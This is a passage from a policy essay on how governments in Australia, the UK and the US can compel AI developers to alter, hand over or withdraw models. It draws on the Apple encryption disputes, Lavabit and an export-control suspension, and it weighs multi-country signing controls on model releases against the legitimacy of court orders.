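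### Australian and British notices

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 deals with technical help more explicitly. It created three instruments:

| Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Asks a company for voluntary help |
| Technical assistance notice | Requires help that the company is already able to give |
| Technical capability notice | Requires the company to build a new ability to help |

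The Act covers a wide range of companies, including foreign ones whose online services have users in Australia, so it could well apply to an AI developer. The help can include installing software or modifying a service. Agencies may use the compulsory notices for purposes such as investigating serious crime or protecting national security, but still need a warrant where the law would otherwise require one. The attorney-general issues capability notices with the communications minister's approval. A company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former senior judge. Disclosing a notice without authorisation can lead to five years in prison.

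The Act's main limit is that a notice may not require a "systemic weakness", defined as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The limit protects the general public but steers agencies towards targeted releases. Agencies could have a case for altering one suspect's copy of a model so that it forwarded his conversations, but an order to weaken every copy would probably exceed the Act.

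Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice with a judicial commissioner's approval. The notice requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator applied. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission. The Act defines an operator broadly, but it is unclear whether the definition includes a company that only offers an AI model. These powers concern access to data, so they would fit an order to copy the ministry's questions better than an order to change the model's answers.

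Apple's dispute with the UK shows how a company can respond to a government order. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that a UK notice required Apple to provide access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature in which only the user holds the keys. Apple then stopped offering the feature in the UK and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

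In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said the UK had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the UK had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. At the end of 2025 the dispute was unresolved and new British users still could not turn the feature on.

Apple had already designed those backups so that it held no keys to them. It could still withdraw the feature from new users, which is close to the fourth order in the table. The UK also tightened its law in 2024. While an operator contests a notice, the amended Act restricts it from making changes that would reduce its ability to help. The Act also lets the government require advance warning of some planned changes.

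### An order to withdraw a model

Governments can also make a model unavailable to everyone. On 13 June 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that new export controls on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had led Anthropic to decide to switch both off for every customer. According to DiMolfetta, officials had ordered the company to limit foreign access, so the suspension went further than the order required. The Future of Life Institute, however, describes the order itself as a suspension. A company that cannot quickly tell which users are foreign may have little choice but to disconnect everyone.

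None of the release controls would have prevented this, because they stop machines from accepting a new model and Anthropic did not need anyone to accept anything. A customer with an installed copy is better off because the approved release keeps working without the developer, although continuing to use it might break the law.

In the example, the foreign ministry would lose the hosted service immediately. The escrow agreement would not help at first, because a suspension is not one of its triggers for releasing the weights. The parties could add a trigger for a long suspension, but an export order might also forbid that release.

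A restriction on foreign access would also disrupt the signing arrangement. The developer needs to show new weights to engineers from another country, deposit a copy abroad and get signatures from at least two foreign holders. If the order made the first two steps illegal, the holders would have no basis for signing, and customers could get no new releases, including urgent fixes. Fallbacks signed in advance would still work on machines that already had them. The disruption is a drawback of spreading the controls across countries, and it gives the government leverage, because the government can offer to lift the restriction if the developer drops the outside signers from its next model.

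### When a developer can answer "we cannot"

When Apple introduced a new version of its phone software in 2014, it told customers that it was "not technically feasible" to extract data from locked phones for a government with a warrant. This was true of the tools Apple had, but it could still write and sign new software. The Justice Department therefore began its 2016 brief by saying that Apple was fully capable of complying with an order to do so.

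It also matters when a developer becomes unable to comply. The Justice Department questioned Apple's claims about the burden of complying by citing reports that Apple was redesigning the iPhone so that the company could not comply with similar orders in future. The department did not ask the court to stop the redesign.

Lavabit, the email provider in the Justice Department's footnote, shows what can happen to a company that resists an order after receiving it. In 2013 a court ordered Lavabit to produce an encryption key during an investigation. Its owner first supplied the key as pages of tiny print, which investigators considered unusable. The court held the company in contempt and fined it $5,000 a day until it produced a usable copy. The owner then shut the service down, and an appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014.

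US courts generally don't punish people for failing to do something they cannot do, but they are much less forgiving if someone created the obstacle to avoid an order. A developer that sends its keys abroad the day after receiving an order would therefore take a serious legal risk, even if it could no longer retrieve them.

| Where the holders are | Control in place before an order | Control created after an order |
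|---|---|---|
| All in the developer's country | "We cannot" is true until the court orders the holders to sign too | The court can order the holders to sign and may punish the developer |
| In several countries | "We cannot" is true for machines that already use the verifier | "We cannot" may be true, but the developer may be in contempt |

The developer should therefore set up the control early, apply it to all customers and record the ordinary security reasons for it, such as protection against stolen keys and rogue employees. The foreign holders should have no offices, staff or large assets in the developer's country, because its courts could use any of these to pressure them. Their own governments can still issue orders. For example, a holder in Australia might receive a notice and be unable to tell the other four.

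Even with good preparation, the developer can truthfully say only that it cannot make its existing customers' machines accept the altered model. It can still train that model, sign it, ask the holders to sign, and build a new product without them. A court could order it to do each of these things and fine it for refusing, so the control protects the ministry better than it protects the developer's managers.

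### Whether a private design should resist a lawful order

The Justice Department thought Apple's design gave a company power that belonged to the courts. A judge had approved the search, the phone's owner had consented and the suspect was dead, yet Apple's engineering still blocked it. In an earlier motion, the government complained that Apple wanted "technology, rather than the law, to control access" to the data. Mondaq's commentary makes a similar argument for the Pentagon, that responsibility for military conduct lies with Congress, the courts and the chain of command rather than with suppliers.

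This objection is stronger against the example than it was against Apple. A court might order a developer to remove a dangerous ability from its model, or to stop it from discriminating against some applicants. Three foreign organisations could block either change, although the country's voters did not choose them and cannot remove them. A dishonest developer could adopt the design to avoid regulation and then blame the holders.

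Apple argued that Congress should decide such a conflict openly, rather than a court under a general law from 1789. It also warned that other governments would demand whatever it built for the FBI. The Justice Department replied that this pressure came from Apple's choice to do business abroad. That may be a fair legal point, but it does not help customers, because a developer that can alter one ministry's model for its own government can do the same for any government with enough leverage.

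The design also leaves the authorities with most of their powers. They can ban a model, fine or prosecute its developer, search the developer's records and refuse to buy from it. The June directive took effect without anyone else's consent. The outside signers only prevent the authorities from making the developer deliver an altered model to customers who believe the developer made the change freely. This seems a reasonable limit on secret orders, particularly those aimed at one customer. The limit is harder to justify when a court publicly orders a developer to make a model safer for everyone.

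The holders' contract could commit them to sign a change that a court has ordered, as long as the log contains the full text of the order and a description of the change. Each customer could still refuse the new model. A government with a good public reason for a change could then get it to the customers who accept it, while a government that needs secrecy could not use this route. The holders would still have to judge orders from courts that their own governments control, or that do whatever the ruling party asks.
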